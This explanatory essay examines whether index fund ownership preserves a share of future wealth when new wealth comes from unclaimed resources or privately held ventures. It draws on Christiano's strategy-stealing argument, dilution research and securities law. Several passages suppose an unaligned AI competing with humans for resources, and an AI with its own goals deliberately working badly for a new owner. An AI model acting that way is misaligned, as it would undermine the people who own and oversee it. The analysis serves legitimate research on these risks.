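# Unowned resources, first-claim races and wealth created outside capital markets

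## Index ownership as a way to keep a share of future wealth

Many people save for the long term by owning a small piece of every large company in their country or the world. They expect to grow richer as companies as a whole do, and to keep the same fraction of the total whichever company does best. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think owning stock could also let people keep a share of the wealth in a future where machines do nearly all the work. This works only if new wealth arises inside companies whose stock the public can buy. Some of it may instead come from things that nobody yet owns, such as orbits around the Earth or sites on the Moon, or from ventures whose founders never sell stock to outsiders.

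### Shares, index funds and the market portfolio

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has one million shares, a person with ten thousand of them owns 1% of it and has a claim on 1% of what remains after the company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. The company can pay part of its profit to the owners in cash (a dividend) or reinvest the profit, in which case the owners gain through a higher share price. Shares usually carry votes, mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the managers. Anyone can buy shares of a listed (or publicly traded) company on a stock exchange. The shares of a private company belong to its founders, some employees and a few invited investors.

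An index is a list of companies with a weight for each. An index fund pools savers' money and buys shares in those companies in proportion to their weights. Its managers don't try to predict which companies will do well. Most large indices weight companies by market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so most of the money goes to the biggest companies. Fortune (2025) reported that ten companies accounted for more than a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies.

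An index of every listed company, weighted by market value, is called the market portfolio. A diversified holder is someone who owns the same small fraction of every listed company, usually through index funds, and does not pick investments.

Suppose the whole market consists of two companies, which reinvest all their profits and issue no new shares. Company A is worth $900 million and grows by 5% a year. Company B is worth $100 million and grows by 10% a year. A diversified holder with 1% of each starts with $10 million. After sixty years, A is worth about $16.8 billion and B about $30.4 billion, and the holder has about $473 million, which is still 1% of the total. The holder did not need to foresee that B would overtake A. Someone who put the same $10 million into A alone would have about $187 million, or 0.4% of the total.

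### The strategy-stealing assumption

In another version of the idea that people could keep a fixed share of the future, they have to compete for it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI, one that pursues goals its users do not share, controls 1%. He asked whether humans could then expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to end up serving their purposes.

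He argues for "yes" by dividing the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred contestants can expect 1% of the final total, so the humans together can expect 99%.

The argument depends on what Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they will want in the long run. The assumption is most plausible for acquiring money and materials, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the proceeds into a different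 bank account.

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, n players each choose an action and split a total payoff of 1. The split depends on their actions and on a fact x about the world that they may not know. The games are symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap payoffs. Taylor proved that if a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, then for any given policy of its opponents it has a reply that earns at least (k − 1)/k of the total in expectation, whatever x is.

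In the proof, the majority copies its opponents. It splits into k − 1 sub-coalitions, each as large as the opposing coalition, and each sub-coalition draws its actions independently from the same probability distribution that the opponents use. The k groups are then interchangeable, so they all have the same expected payoff and the opponents get at most 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's numbers. The sub-coalitions do not have to coordinate with one another, which helps because it is harder for a large group than a small one to keep a shared plan secret.

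The guarantee is weaker than it may look. It rises in steps, and a commenter on the post noted that in some games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half of the total. Taylor also noted that the majority has to know something about its opponents' policy, and that in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. The majority therefore has to copy a method for turning a player's own circumstances into resources, and Taylor left open how anyone could learn such a method by watching a rival.

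In the discussion below his post, Christiano explained that "stealing" is a term from game theory and involves no spying. The aligned AI uses whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, without waiting to see what the unaligned AI does. Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, doubted that this would be enough, because the AI's users might overlook the value of some resource, such as a strategic location or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that if users expected their rivals' resources to prove more useful, they would want their own AI to gather the same ones. Dai answered with the example of a person playing chess against a superhuman program. The person knows that the program is getting into better positions, but can do nothing about it except let a program of their own choose every move.

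Dai's objection is especially strong where the resource has no owner. A group that waits a year to copy a successful claimant finds the site occupied, whereas a group that waits a year to copy a successful investor can still buy the same shares, perhaps at a higher price. The symmetry in Taylor's proof holds among contestants who choose their actions without waiting for one another's results, so it does not cover the late claimant.

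Christiano offered the assumption as a plausible default and listed eleven ways in which it could fail. He thought the most important was a failure of alignment itself: if people can build capable AI systems but cannot make them pursue human goals, then building one is a good strategy only for whoever shares the machine's goals. (He set aside the speed of space colonization as a minor influence on the outcome.)

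### The alignment tax and the passive-ownership reply

Even if alignment succeeds, it may carry an alignment tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of an AI system that does what its users want, compared with one built without that requirement. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes two ways of dealing with it. Developers can be brought to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among themselves, or research can reduce it.

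Machine-learning researchers usually measure a narrow form of the tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a model's score on a set of general tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes several studies that found such a loss. In one, training a model on human feedback made it worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Another trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the one that improved safety more also reduced general ability more. The tax also depends on the method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the data from which a model first learns had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

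None of these figures translates directly into money. A model that loses two points on a reading test might earn its owner as much as before, or might lose every contract to a slightly better rival. In Christiano's contest, the relevant tax is the difference between the rates at which each side's resources grow, and even a small difference is serious if it persists. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates this with a person who has $100 and accidentally gives half of it to a competing investment firm. The person's money doubles every year and the firm's triples. After ten years, the person has $51,200 and the firm has almost $3 million, so the person's share of the total has fallen from half to 1.7%.

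Share ownership appears to offer a way round this, because people who bear the alignment tax do not have to match the growth of those who avoid it, so long as they own part of the fastest-growing businesses. In the two-company example, suppose firm A uses only AI systems its customers can trust, while firm B accepts fewer restrictions and grows twice as fast. A's customers and employees fall behind if they hold only A's shares, but if they hold the market portfolio, they keep their 1% and benefit from B's faster growth.

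*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) describes a version of this reply that its author hears fairly often, and goes on to reject it. In this version, humanity becomes a class of rentiers, people who live on income from what they own, while AI systems produce nearly everything. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes a related argument about inequality among people. Once everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, so the ranking of people by wealth never changes. The argument's author considers this prospect bleak, but it would reassure a diversified holder worried about being left behind.

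The reply also requires that property rights survive. Guive Assadi, interviewed in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), argued that they could, even if AI systems had no use for human labour and humans were "pure rentiers". He reasoned that AI systems that own property would have a reason to leave human property alone, because expropriating humans might damage the capital markets that the AI systems also rely on.

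Passive ownership is much less demanding than strategy-stealing. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two main reasons why copying a rival might fail: people may not understand the rival's strategy, or they may be unable to carry it out. A shareholder doesn't need to understand a company's strategy or carry it out. For example, someone who owns 1% of a mining company receives 1% of its profits without knowing any geology.

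An index fund owner doesn't have to join the race, but gains from a claim only if the claimant sold shares to the public before the claim became valuable. A group that copies the claimant's strategy competes with its own rockets, lawyers and engineers, and has a chance of arriving first. Christiano's assumption doesn't support relying on an index fund, because it concerns what a group could gain by acting as the AI acts, and a group that only owns an index fund isn't doing that.

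### Where wealth can escape an index

Index owners can lose part of their share of future wealth when somebody takes a resource that had no owner. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers a country that seizes unclaimed resources, above all in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system would dwarf every economy on Earth. Existing shareholders would have no stake in that energy beforehand and would not automatically gain one when the country took it. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources or only something closer to its existing share.

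Wealth can also bypass index fund owners without any race for unclaimed resources, when a business grows without selling shares. For example, an engineer might buy a workshop with a small loan, repay the loan out of profits, and use later profits to buy a second workshop and then a tenth. Outsiders never get a chance to invest because the engineer never needs their money. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes industrialists who built their businesses this way, and compares them with the founders of successful websites and apps, who needed so little outside capital that they kept unusually large stakes. According to the essay, the pattern should be strongest in new and fast-growing sectors, where an index fund is also least likely to be invested.

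A single venture can both claim unowned resources and stay closed to outside investors, as when a private company claims a lunar site and pays for the next expedition out of the proceeds of the first. But these two ways for index owners to miss out on new wealth call for different evidence. Whether unowned resources matter depends on how much they are worth and on the rules for claiming them, while the importance of closed ventures depends on why founders sell shares at all, and at what stage.

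### Poorer, smaller or less influential

The claim that index investors will "lose out" can mean that they will have less money, less purchasing power or a smaller share of all wealth. Suppose the two-company example also includes Company C, which its founder finances alone and never lists. After sixty years, C is worth $47.3 billion, as much as A and B together. The diversified holder still has $473 million. The holder may have lost no purchasing power, and may even have gained some if C's products are cheap and useful, but the holding has fallen from 1% to 0.5% of all wealth.

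Now suppose that C grew partly by taking customers from A and B, and that these two are worth half what they would otherwise have been. The holder then has $236 million, a third of 1% of the total. This displacement, a shift of profits from existing companies to new ones, leaves the holder poorer than if C had never existed, though still far richer than at the start.

A purely relative loss matters a great deal to anyone bidding against the founder of C for something in fixed supply, such as land in a particular city, but little to someone who wants wealth for food, medicine and a comfortable house, provided that these stay cheap. According to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, almost all humans could live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

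Christiano's assumption is about influence over the long-run future, of which money is one source. He noted that some strategies for gaining influence do not depend on resources, such as skilful manoeuvres in a parliament with obscure rules. A holder could therefore keep exactly 1% of the world's wealth and still lose influence to somebody better placed to use such strategies.

Shareholders face a version of this problem inside the companies they own. Managers know the business and give it their full attention, whereas an investor with a tiny stake in thousands of companies has little reason to study any one of them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that the gap would widen if AI systems ran the companies and worked faster than their owners could follow, so humans might lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership. Its political forecast is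 more hopeful, with human political power on Earth outlasting human economic power and governments passing on part of the surplus to people who no longer work.

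## How a diversified portfolio can lose ground to total wealth

The market in the previous section always contained the same two companies, so a holder who did nothing kept 1% of it for sixty years. Real stock exchanges regularly add new companies, and old companies issue new shares. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, followed a hypothetical investor who bought every share listed in the United States in 1926 and never traded again. Ten years later, this portfolio made up about 60% of the market. By the 2010s it made up about a tenth, mostly because it held large, old companies such as General Electric and Coca-Cola.

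An index fund does better than this because it buys the newcomers. But unless its investors put in more money, it has to sell some of what it already owns to buy them.

### Selling old shares to buy new ones

Suppose a market is worth $100 billion at the end of a year, with $98 billion in companies that were there at the start and $2 billion in companies that joined during the year. A diversified holder who began with 1% of every company and spent the year's dividends has $980 million in shares, none of it in the entrants. To own the same fraction of every company, the holder sells 2% of each old holding and uses the $19.6 million to buy shares in the entrants. The trade costs nothing, but the holder now owns 0.98% of every company, down from 1% at the start of the year.

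Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), in *Drifting apart*, built a theory of share prices on this operation. In their model, the companies that enter in a given year produce a fraction 1 − exp(−u) of total output, and older companies produce the remaining exp(−u). Here u is the dilution rate, the yearly rate at which companies newly entering the market reduce the fraction of it that existing companies make up. In the example above, exp(−u) is 0.98, so u is just over 2%. Dividends are proportional to output, which gives (with growth rates in logarithms, so that they add up from year to year):

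growth of existing companies' dividends = growth of total dividends − u

A holder who spends all dividends and adds no money therefore keeps a fraction exp(−u) of the original stake after one year and exp(−50u) after fifty. If u is 2%, the holder keeps 37% after fifty years.

Index publishers handle the same arithmetic with a divisor. They divide the total value of the member companies by this number to get the level of the index. When a company joins, the total rises although no investor has gained anything, so the publisher raises the divisor to keep the index level unchanged. The divisor works like a count of the index's shares, and in the model it grows at exactly the rate u. Dividing total dividends by the divisor gives the index's dividends per share, which is the income the holder in the example can spend.

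Today's market price therefore reflects only the dividends of existing companies. Suppose that listed companies pay $6 billion a year, that total dividends grow by 3% a year and that investors require a return of 7%. An investor who expected to receive all future dividends would value the market at $6 billion / (0.07 − 0.03), or $150 billion. But if u is 2%, the dividends of today's companies grow by only 1% a year, and the market is worth $6 billion / (0.07 − 0.01), or $100 billion. Investors who foresee this dilution pay less for their shares and still earn 7%, but those who spend their dividends will own a shrinking part of the market.

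### Measuring the dilution rate

American dividends show a gap of about this size. Gârleanu and colleagues found that total dividends in the United States grew about 2% a year faster than the dividends per share of the S&P 500 from 1958 to 2012. When they added the cumulative effect of new companies back to the per-share figures, the two series followed the same trend, so they attribute most of the gap to new companies.

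Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, had already reached a similar figure in two other ways. They first compared the total value of American listed shares with an index of share prices. If total value rises tenfold while prices rise fivefold, the number of shares must have doubled (leaving aside share splits, which cancel out). Between the end of 1925 and the end of 2001, the ratio of total value to prices rose to 5.49 times its starting level, which implies that the number of shares grew by 2.3% a year. They adjusted for the addition of whole exchanges to their database in 1962 and 1972.

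Their other comparison set growth in dividends per share against economic growth in 16 countries from 1900 to 2000. Dividends per share lagged the economy by an average of 2.3% a year in the seven countries that escaped heavy war damage, and by 4.1% in the nine that suffered it. The gap was smallest in Sweden, at 0.2%, and largest in Japan, at 7.5%.

Both methods gave 2.3% partly by coincidence, because they measure different things. The share count includes new shares issued by existing companies, net of buybacks. The comparison with economic growth also includes the effect of population growth. Measured against output per person, the lag in the seven luckier countries was only 1.1%. The Japanese figure is not a pure dilution rate, because the bombing of factories would have reduced dividends even if nobody had founded a new company.

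For new listings alone, Pedersen gives an average of 1.2% of the American market's value per year between 1926 and 2015, about half of Bernstein and Arnott's figure. Gârleanu and colleagues also directly estimated the yearly value of entrants at 2.3% of the market, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 3%. The studies cover different years and define entrants differently, so a range of 1% to 2.5% is about as precise as the evidence allows. The rate may also be rising. In a draft of *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, Gârleanu and Panageas (2022) plotted a 20-year average of the dilution from new companies and found an upward trend over recent decades.

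Even a perfect record of the stock market would miss some of the ways a diversified portfolio can lose ground to total wealth. Companies often list years after their founding, so today's u partly reflects old innovations. A listed company may issue shares to buy a private one, which dilutes its existing shareholders without adding a company to the index. Companies that never list do not enter u, however large they become, so their value needs a separate estimate.

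### Displacement and the equity premium

Dilution varies, so investors cannot simply allow for it in the price as they could if it were a steady 2%. People who own old companies do badly in the years when new companies take the most from them. Gârleanu and colleagues argue that this risk helps to explain the equity premium, the extra return that shares have earned on average over safe short-term government debt. Economists have long found the premium hard to explain, because total consumption is so steady that owning shares does not look very risky.

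In the model, total consumption is a poor guide to how the typical shareholder fares, because valuable new companies go to a tiny, random minority of people, and nobody can sell in advance the chance of receiving one. Everybody else's consumption grows more slowly than total output, by an amount u. A year of brilliant inventions can therefore leave almost every shareholder worse off while the economy grows. If γ measures risk aversion, an extra dollar is worth exp(γu) times as much to such a shareholder as total output alone would imply. The market portfolio tends to do badly in those years, so it has to offer a higher average return to attract buyers.

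To estimate how much higher, Gârleanu and colleagues statistically separated lasting shifts between old and new companies from other movements in dividends. A shift of typical size (one standard deviation) coincided with a market fall of about 5%. They then built a portfolio that behaves like the market without the effect of these shifts. From 1966 to 2012, it would have earned about 4% a year more than safe debt, roughly two percentage points less than the market. By this estimate, displacement accounts for about a third of the equity premium.

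That fraction is uncertain. A second method attributes even more of the premium to displacement, but its margins of error are so wide that the adjusted portfolio might have earned no more than safe debt. The simplest version of the model also needs a γ of around 10 to produce a premium of two percentage points. Someone that risk-averse would pay over 4% of their wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 10% of it. Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman also derive a high premium from the unequal distribution of gains from innovation, but Papanikolaou is an author of both papers, so this support is not fully independent.

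The premium pays shareholders for bearing the risk, but it does not restore their share of total wealth, because everyone else who owns shares also earns it, including the founders of firms that entered the market last year.

### Paid-for capital and free claims

Bernstein and Arnott go too far when they describe each 1% of new shares as a 1% rise in market value in which existing shareholders "did not (could not) participate". A company that sells new shares at a fair price receives cash for them, so its existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of a larger company. They can also buy the new shares themselves. According to Pedersen, American dividends averaged 4.2% of market value a year between 1926 and 2015, so a shareholder could have kept up with dilution of 2.3% by reinvesting a little over half of them.

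Whether dilution makes a holder lose ground depends on what the entrants cost to create. Take the $100 billion market again, with dividends of $6 billion and entrants worth about $2 billion a year. Suppose first that the entrants are factories that cost $2 billion to build, paid for by investors. Investors as a group receive $6 billion, put $2 billion into the factories and spend the other $4 billion. A holder with 1% receives $60 million, pays $20 million for 1% of the factories, spends the other $40 million and still owns 1% of everything.

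Suppose instead that the entrants are sites that nobody owned until their founders claimed them at no cost. Nobody had to build anything, so the average owner could spend the whole dividend. A holder who also spends the whole dividend has to sell old shares to buy part of the sites, and ends the year with 0.98% of the market. The index and its dividends per share look the same as with the factories, and u is 2% in both cases.

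The insider rent rate, ρ, measures the difference. It is the value that founders and claimants receive each year in new claims without paying for it, as a fraction of total wealth. It is zero for the factories and 2% for the free sites. Most real ventures fall in between. If entrants worth $2 billion cost $1.5 billion to create, 1.5 percentage points of u are paid-for capital and ρ is 0.5%.

The main model in *Drifting apart* treats all of u as rent. In an earlier draft, Gârleanu and colleagues state that creating a company in the model requires no resources. An appendix to the later version relaxes this assumption in two ways. In one variant, new companies need new capital, which households provide by consuming less. Each extra unit of capital produces less than the one before, so founders still earn more than the cost of the capital, and everyone else's consumption still falls behind total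 consumption. In the other variant, investors pay for innovation, but a successful innovator keeps a fraction ν of the company's value because the project would fail without the innovator. In that case, ρ is roughly ν times u, or 0.5% if ν is a quarter and u is 2%.

Selling the shares later does not reduce ρ. If a founder claims a site for nothing and sells it to index funds for its full value of $2 billion, the founder gains $2 billion. The funds' investors now own the site but gain nothing from the purchase, because they paid what it was worth.

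In a revised version of *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth*, Gârleanu and Panageas (2025) show that an earlier sale can change who gets the gain. In their model, some new ideas go to existing companies, some go to founders who sell a fraction of their shares through private-equity funds before anyone knows which ideas will succeed, and the rest go to founders who sell nothing in advance. Even if every founder sells everything early and every investor can buy a piece of every venture, existing investors' wealth grows more slowly than total wealth by a constant amount, because they have paid the founders what the ideas were worth on average. But if the ideas turn out to be worth a hundred times more than anyone expected, that gain goes to the investors rather than the founders.

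Index funds usually buy late. Pedersen notes that newly listed shares have typically risen 10–20% above their offer price when trading began, and estimates that missing this rise costs a passive investor about 0.18% a year compared with an informed buyer who buys at the offer price. Buying companies as they join the S&P 500 and selling them as they leave costs about 0.21–0.28% a year. These are small losses, worth about a tenth of a holder's stake over fifty years. Index funds also cannot share in any rise in value before the offering. Pedersen points out that nobody can invest passively in private companies, because nobody can demand a part of every private deal on the same terms as the other buyers.

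### Fifty years of insider rents

A short derivation shows how ρ affects a holder over time. Let W be total wealth, and suppose that all existing wealth earns the same return R. Leave out wages and taxes. Each year, owners on average spend a certain fraction of their wealth, and founders receive new claims worth ρW more than it cost to create them. Total wealth then grows at R − (average spending rate) + ρ. Money that investors put into new factories needs no term of its own, because it only turns one form of wealth into another. The holder's wealth grows at R − (own spending rate). Subtracting the first growth rate from the second gives:

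growth rate of the holder's share = average spending rate − own spending rate − ρ

The return R cancels out, so high stock market returns don't raise the holder's share of total wealth. The dilution rate u affects the share only through the part of it that is rent. If the holder spends at the average rate, the share shrinks each year to exp(−ρ) times its previous value. The table shows how much of the initial share remains after fifty years if the average owner spends 4% of their wealth annually.

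| ρ | Holder spends 4% | Holder spends 2% | Holder spends nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 165% | 448% |
| 5% | 8% | 22% | 61% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.8% | 5% |

At a ρ of 1%, a fairly thrifty holder's share of total wealth grows. At 5%, even a holder who spends nothing for fifty years loses more than a third of the initial share, because the average owner spends 4% a year and no holder can outsave the average owner by more than that. The American stock market has not seen dilution of 5% a year over any half-century since 1926, let alone rents of that size. The rates in the lower rows would require a larger rush of claims than any before, or a great deal of wealth in companies that never list.

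Wages and taxes would change the numbers. If other people save part of their wages, total wealth grows faster and the holder's share falls further. A tax on founders' gains would slow the fall if the government passed the proceeds on to everyone else.

Gârleanu and Panageas tested the assumption that all existing wealth earns the same return, since the very rich might beat the index by buying into private ventures. They followed the 200 richest people on each year's Forbes list of the 400 wealthiest Americans. Their wealth grew at about the total return of the S&P 500 minus 2% a year, as one would expect if they earned the market return and spent 2% of their wealth annually. This suggests that people who are already rich do not outperform the index by much.

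In a more dramatic comparison, the earlier draft by Gârleanu and Panageas reports that the families who were American billionaires in 2003 had roughly doubled their wealth by 2016. The total wealth of American billionaires quadrupled over the same period, mainly because new people joined them. The established families' share therefore halved in 13 years, a decline of about 5% a year. This figure overstates the rent rate, because a person whose fortune grows from $900 million to $1.1 billion adds the whole $1.1 billion to the total. The comparison still suggests that even rich families with expert advisers lose ground to newcomers.

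### A single large claim

A constant ρ suits a steady stream of new ventures. Claimants might instead take a very large resource within a few years, as in Forethought's example of a country that seizes most of the solar system. A one-off calculation is more useful for that case.

Suppose that existing wealth W consists entirely of listed companies and that a holder owns a share s of it. Somebody then claims resources worth V, after subtracting the cost of claiming them. If listed companies capture a fraction q of V, the holder's wealth becomes s(W + qV) and total wealth becomes W + V, so the share s becomes

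s(W + qV) / (W + V)

If the new resources are worth ten times all existing wealth and listed companies capture none of them, the holder's share falls from s to s/11. Someone who had 1% of the world's wealth now has 0.09%, although the holding is worth as much as before. A ρ of 5% would take 48 years to cause the same relative loss. If listed companies capture half of the resources, the share becomes 6s/11, or 0.55% in this example, and the holder is six times as rich as before.

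The share approaches qs as V grows. If q is a half, doubling V from ten to twenty times existing wealth lowers the share only from 0.55s to 0.52s. With V at twenty, reducing q from a half to a tenth would cut the share to less than 0.15s. For very large resources, then, a holder's share depends much more on who makes the claim than on exactly how much the claim is worth.

Only value that listed companies obtain without paying for it counts towards q. If a listed mining company pays a claimant $1 billion for a site worth $1 billion, q does not rise. It also does not rise if a private claimant lists at full value after making its claim.

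### When new wealth lowers old profits

These calculations assume that the old companies keep their value. That is reasonable if the new resource serves new uses, as when a company gathers sunlight in orbit to power its own machines there. It is less reasonable for a company that brings platinum back from an asteroid, because it sells to the same customers as listed mining companies and pushes down the price. This displacement makes holders poorer and also reduces their share of total wealth.

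The theory treats displacement as a normal effect of innovation. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) describes how innovation increases competition, which reduces the profits of existing companies and makes older workers' skills less valuable. In the 2025 model, total output is proportional to A^(1−α) and the profit on each product design is proportional to A^(−α), where A is the number of designs in use and α is between 0 and 1. New designs add to total output but reduce the profit on every old one. With α at 0.8, which corresponds to the usual calibration that Gârleanu and colleagues report for models of this kind, doubling the number of designs raises total output by 15% and cuts the profit on each old design by 43%.

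The American data suggest a similar but smaller effect. In one statistical model in *Drifting apart*, a displacement shift of typical size permanently lowered the index's dividends per share by about 4.4%. In another, the fall was between 3% and 8%, depending on how many years had passed.

Displacement fits easily into the formula for a single claim. If the old companies lose a fraction d of their value, W becomes (1 − d)W, and the holder's share becomes

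s((1 − d)W + qV) / ((1 − d)W + V)

If V is ten times W, listed companies capture none of V, and half of the old value is lost, the holder's share of total wealth falls from s to s/21, and the holder has half as much money as before.

Holders who own enough of the new wealth can still come out ahead. In the 2025 model, a surge of new ventures is good news for investors who can buy all of every venture in advance. It is bad news if founders sell only a small enough part, and always bad news if they sell nothing until afterwards. For a single claim, the holder is no poorer if the new value that listed companies capture (qV) is at least as large as the old value that disappears (dW). If half of the old value disappears and the new resources are worth ten times W, listed companies need to capture only 5% of the new resources to make up the holder's loss in money, but all of them to preserve the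 holder's share of total wealth.

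## Why some ventures sell no shares to outsiders

Listed companies will own little of a new resource if the people who claim it never sell shares to the public. Selling shares brings in money for growth and spreads the risk of failure over many people. Founders who don't sell may be unable to, may think the price is too low, or may have no use for the money. A change in the law could open a venture to outside investors if only the law keeps it closed, but it would not give a founder who doesn't need investors a reason to sell.

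### Promises that a founder cannot make

Suppose a founder wants to build a factory that costs $10 million and will bring in $30 million after a year if the founder stays to run it. Without the founder, the machines would fetch $4 million second-hand. An investor pays the $10 million for half of the proceeds. Once the machines are in place, the founder threatens to leave unless the investor accepts less. The investor's only alternative is to sell the machines, so a founder who bargains hard enough can push the investor down to about $4 million. An investor who foresees this will put in only $4 million. If the founder does not have the other $6 million, nobody builds the factory, although it would have made a profit of $20 million.

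Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed this problem in *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994). People can sell their machines, but the law does not let them irrevocably sell their own future work, so a founder can always quit. This limits how much investors can count on getting back, and some profitable projects find no funding. Investors can count on more if the assets last a long time and are useful to other people. A bank can therefore lend a lot against a ship but hardly anything against half-finished software that only its author understands.

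Hart and Moore wrote about loans, but similar reasoning applies to shares, especially shares in ideas the founder has not had yet. An investor who buys part of a founder's company today has no claim on the company the founder starts next year. Investors partly protect themselves by making founders earn their shares over several years, but no contract can make a founder come up with new ideas. Founders therefore keep part of the gain even when they have outside investors, as in the variant of Gârleanu and colleagues' model in which the innovator keeps a fraction ν of the company.

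This obstacle might disappear if the entrepreneur is an AI system. Such entrepreneurs would be capital that people own and pass down, as Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). An owner could sell the system, or pledge it to a lender who would take over its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) if the owner failed to repay. In the factory example, a lender who could seize both the machines and the manager would have $30 million of security for a $10 million loan.

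Model weights are worse collateral than a ship in one respect, because a borrower can hand them over and secretly keep a copy. An AI system with goals of its own might also work badly for a new owner, which would give it some of the bargaining power that human founders have today.

Trammell and Patel add that founders' gains currently cause some turnover among the rich, since the biggest new fortunes do not all go to the biggest investors of the past. If the entrepreneurs are AI systems that investors own, the investors also receive the founders' gains. That could help a diversified holder when a listed company owns the system that produces the next great idea. The shareholders then receive a gain that would have gone to a human founder, and the insider rent rate, ρ, falls. When a private company owns the system, the diversified holder gets nothing. The private company could now sell shares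 in its future ideas, but its owners might not want to.

### Technology that outsiders cannot value

Suppose half of all young companies have a secret process worth $100 million, the other half have one worth $20 million, and only insiders know which is which. Outsiders will pay at most $60 million for a company picked at random. The owners of the better companies refuse to sell at that price, so only the worse ones remain for sale, and buyers who realize this will pay no more than $20 million.

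A large investor can escape the problem by hiring engineers who inspect the process and promise to keep it secret. If it wants a $20 million stake, it can afford to spend $200,000 on this, but someone with $1,000 to invest can't. In the stock market, small savers rely on prices set by better-informed traders, as index funds do completely, but a private company has no public price. The founder could publish the details of the process to convince everybody, but competitors would read them too.

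Trammell and Patel think this problem is growing. They report that the fraction of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by 2025. They say economists mainly attribute the rise to intangibles, such as a company's own technology, which are harder to value than equipment. They expect intangibles to make up a larger part of companies' value as technology advances. Small investors would then continue to offer less for these companies' shares than large private investors do, and more of the returns would stay private.

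AI could instead make intangibles easier to price. An AI reviewer might read all of a company's code and laboratory records for a few dollars. The seller could then delete that copy of the reviewer and keep only its valuation, whereas a human engineer would remember any trade secrets. Buyers would still have to trust that the seller had shown the reviewer everything. Technologies with no precedent would also be hard for the reviewer to value, and those are the ones a holder most needs to own.

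### Legal limits on who may buy

In the United States, a company that offers shares to the public normally has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission and publish detailed information. According to Orcutt (2025), many companies decide that registration is not worth the burden and use an exemption instead. The most important exemption, Rule 506, is much faster and cheaper, but it essentially limits sales to accredited investors. Individuals usually qualify with a net worth above $1 million, not counting their home, or an income above $200,000 a year. Anderson (2023) explains that the government wanted only "sophisticated" people to buy risky investments such as hedge funds, and used wealth as a proxy for sophistication.

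The rules also discourage private companies from having more than 2,000 shareholders of record (The Lowdown Blog, 2026). A company with many small investors may have to publish information much as a listed company does, so it has a reason to prefer a few large ones. Websites such as Forge Global and Hiive now show prices for private shares, but according to the blog, an individual is very unlikely to be able to buy shares directly in most companies close to listing.

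At the start of 2026, The Information's *AI Could Be a Money Pit for Individual Investors* reported that some of the biggest AI companies sold shares only on private markets, mostly to institutions and wealthy people. Ordinary savers could buy a small indirect stake through listed companies, such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Trammell and Patel consider this only a partial remedy.

These laws restrict buyers more than sellers. A founder who wants the public's money can register and list, so the law alone does not keep a venture closed. The exemption makes staying private easier, because a company can raise enormous sums without the public's money. For example, xAI raised $20 billion from a group of large investors in a single private round. Without such rounds, more companies would have to list early or grow slowly.

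Automation does not change the legal test. A saver with an excellent AI adviser might understand a private company better than a millionaire without one, but still cannot legally buy its shares. Automation undermines the original reason for the test, though, and legislators might replace it.

### The cost of a listing

A company that lists its shares has to pay banks, lawyers and auditors, and regularly publish accounts that its competitors can read. Trammell and Patel argue that companies accept these burdens only to reach a much larger pool of money. The extra buyers bid up the price and make the shares easier to sell. If a few people owned almost all wealth, few companies would pay for access to "everyone else's nickels".

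Suppose listing a company worth $10 billion costs $200 million in total. If demand from ordinary savers raises the value of its shares by 5%, the owners gain $500 million, so the listing is worthwhile. If ordinary savers are so poor that their demand adds only 0.1%, the owners would gain only $10 million, so they keep the company private.

Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is about 0.75 for wealth in the United States and appears to be well over 0.9 for ownership of public shares. The highest recorded figure for income within a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that after full automation, the figure for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

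The share of wealth held by rich people could rise further, because they tend to save more and have access to better investments. A significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very quickly, largely by taking customers from older ones, and most of these firms are private while they grow. Large private investors therefore grow richer than everyone else, and as they come to own more of the world's wealth, companies have less reason to list their shares.

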